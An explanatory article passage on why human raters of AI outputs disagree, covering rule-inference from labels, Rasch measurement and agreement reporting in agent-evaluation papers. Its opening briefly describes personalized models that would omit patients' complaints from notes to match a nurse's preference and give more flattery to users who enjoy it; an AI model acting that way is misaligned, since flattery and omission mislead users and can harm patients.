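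Personal and group models suit matters of taste, such as a nurse's preference for bullet points, which harms no one. But if a nurse prefers notes that omit patients' complaints, a model should not leave them out just because it has learned her preference accurately. These models would also give more flattery to a user who enjoys it.

### Finding out why raters disagree

The right remedy depends on the cause of the disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes. Raters who have misunderstood the task need better training, and a vague policy needs clearer wording. If raters hold different values, the company has to decide how to accommodate them.

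Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people often can't accurately report how they decided. Oesterling's team instead infers each rater's rules from their labels. The method marks which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in a text, then finds a simple rule that predicts which texts the rater will call unsafe. If one rater's rule depends on the user's question and another's depends on the chatbot's answer, one of them has probably misread the instructions.

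The rules predicted more than 80% of labels when the raters were AI models. But a rule can predict a verdict without being the reason for it, especially if two concepts often appear together. The method also assumes that people call a text unsafe because of what it contains, so it would be hard to use it to explain the low marks from the psychiatrist who objected that the chatbot had failed to say it was an AI. It can't always separate disagreements caused by vague wording from those caused by different values, because, as Oesterling and colleagues admit, clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

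*Rating the Raters* (2026) uses an older approach, Rasch measurement, which requires a rating scale to work the same way for every rater. If equally strict nurses and doctors answer one question on the form differently, the question may mean different things to them. A company using the form can rewrite that question before concluding that the professions have different standards.

### Reporting who rated

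All of these methods require a record of who gave which verdict, and even basic reporting is often missing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined 55 papers related to evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic corrected for chance. Others gave only a raw percentage, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

Caban also judged that 80% of the papers used agreement statistics wrongly, incompletely or not at all, but this figure is much less certain. He had three AI models classify the same papers, and the four raters agreed well on which statistic a paper reported (alpha = 0.83) but much less on whether its practice was acceptable (alpha = 0.55). Their estimates of the failure rate ranged from 61% to 84%. He had also chosen the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the rates may not apply to the whole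 field.

He proposes requiring evaluation reports to state how much raters agree, with a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety ratings and 0.80 for decisions about releasing a system. The reporting requirement is sensible, but the minimums could do harm if companies met them by hiring raters who think alike. Two hundred nurses from one hospital might reach 0.80 more easily than a mix of nurses, doctors and patients, but their verdicts could be less useful to people outside that hospital.

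A minimum also does not protect against consistent error. In an example from Caban, a program checks answers about the capital of France and accepts any that contain "Paris", so it would pass "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

A more useful report on the handover notes would give the raters' occupations, workplaces and countries, how the company selected and calibrated them, and the exact question they answered. It would also give the level of agreement among nurses, among doctors and between the two groups, and include individual ratings where privacy allows. A hospital with a different mix of staff could then reweight the ratings to match its own, or see that the raters included nobody like its patients.
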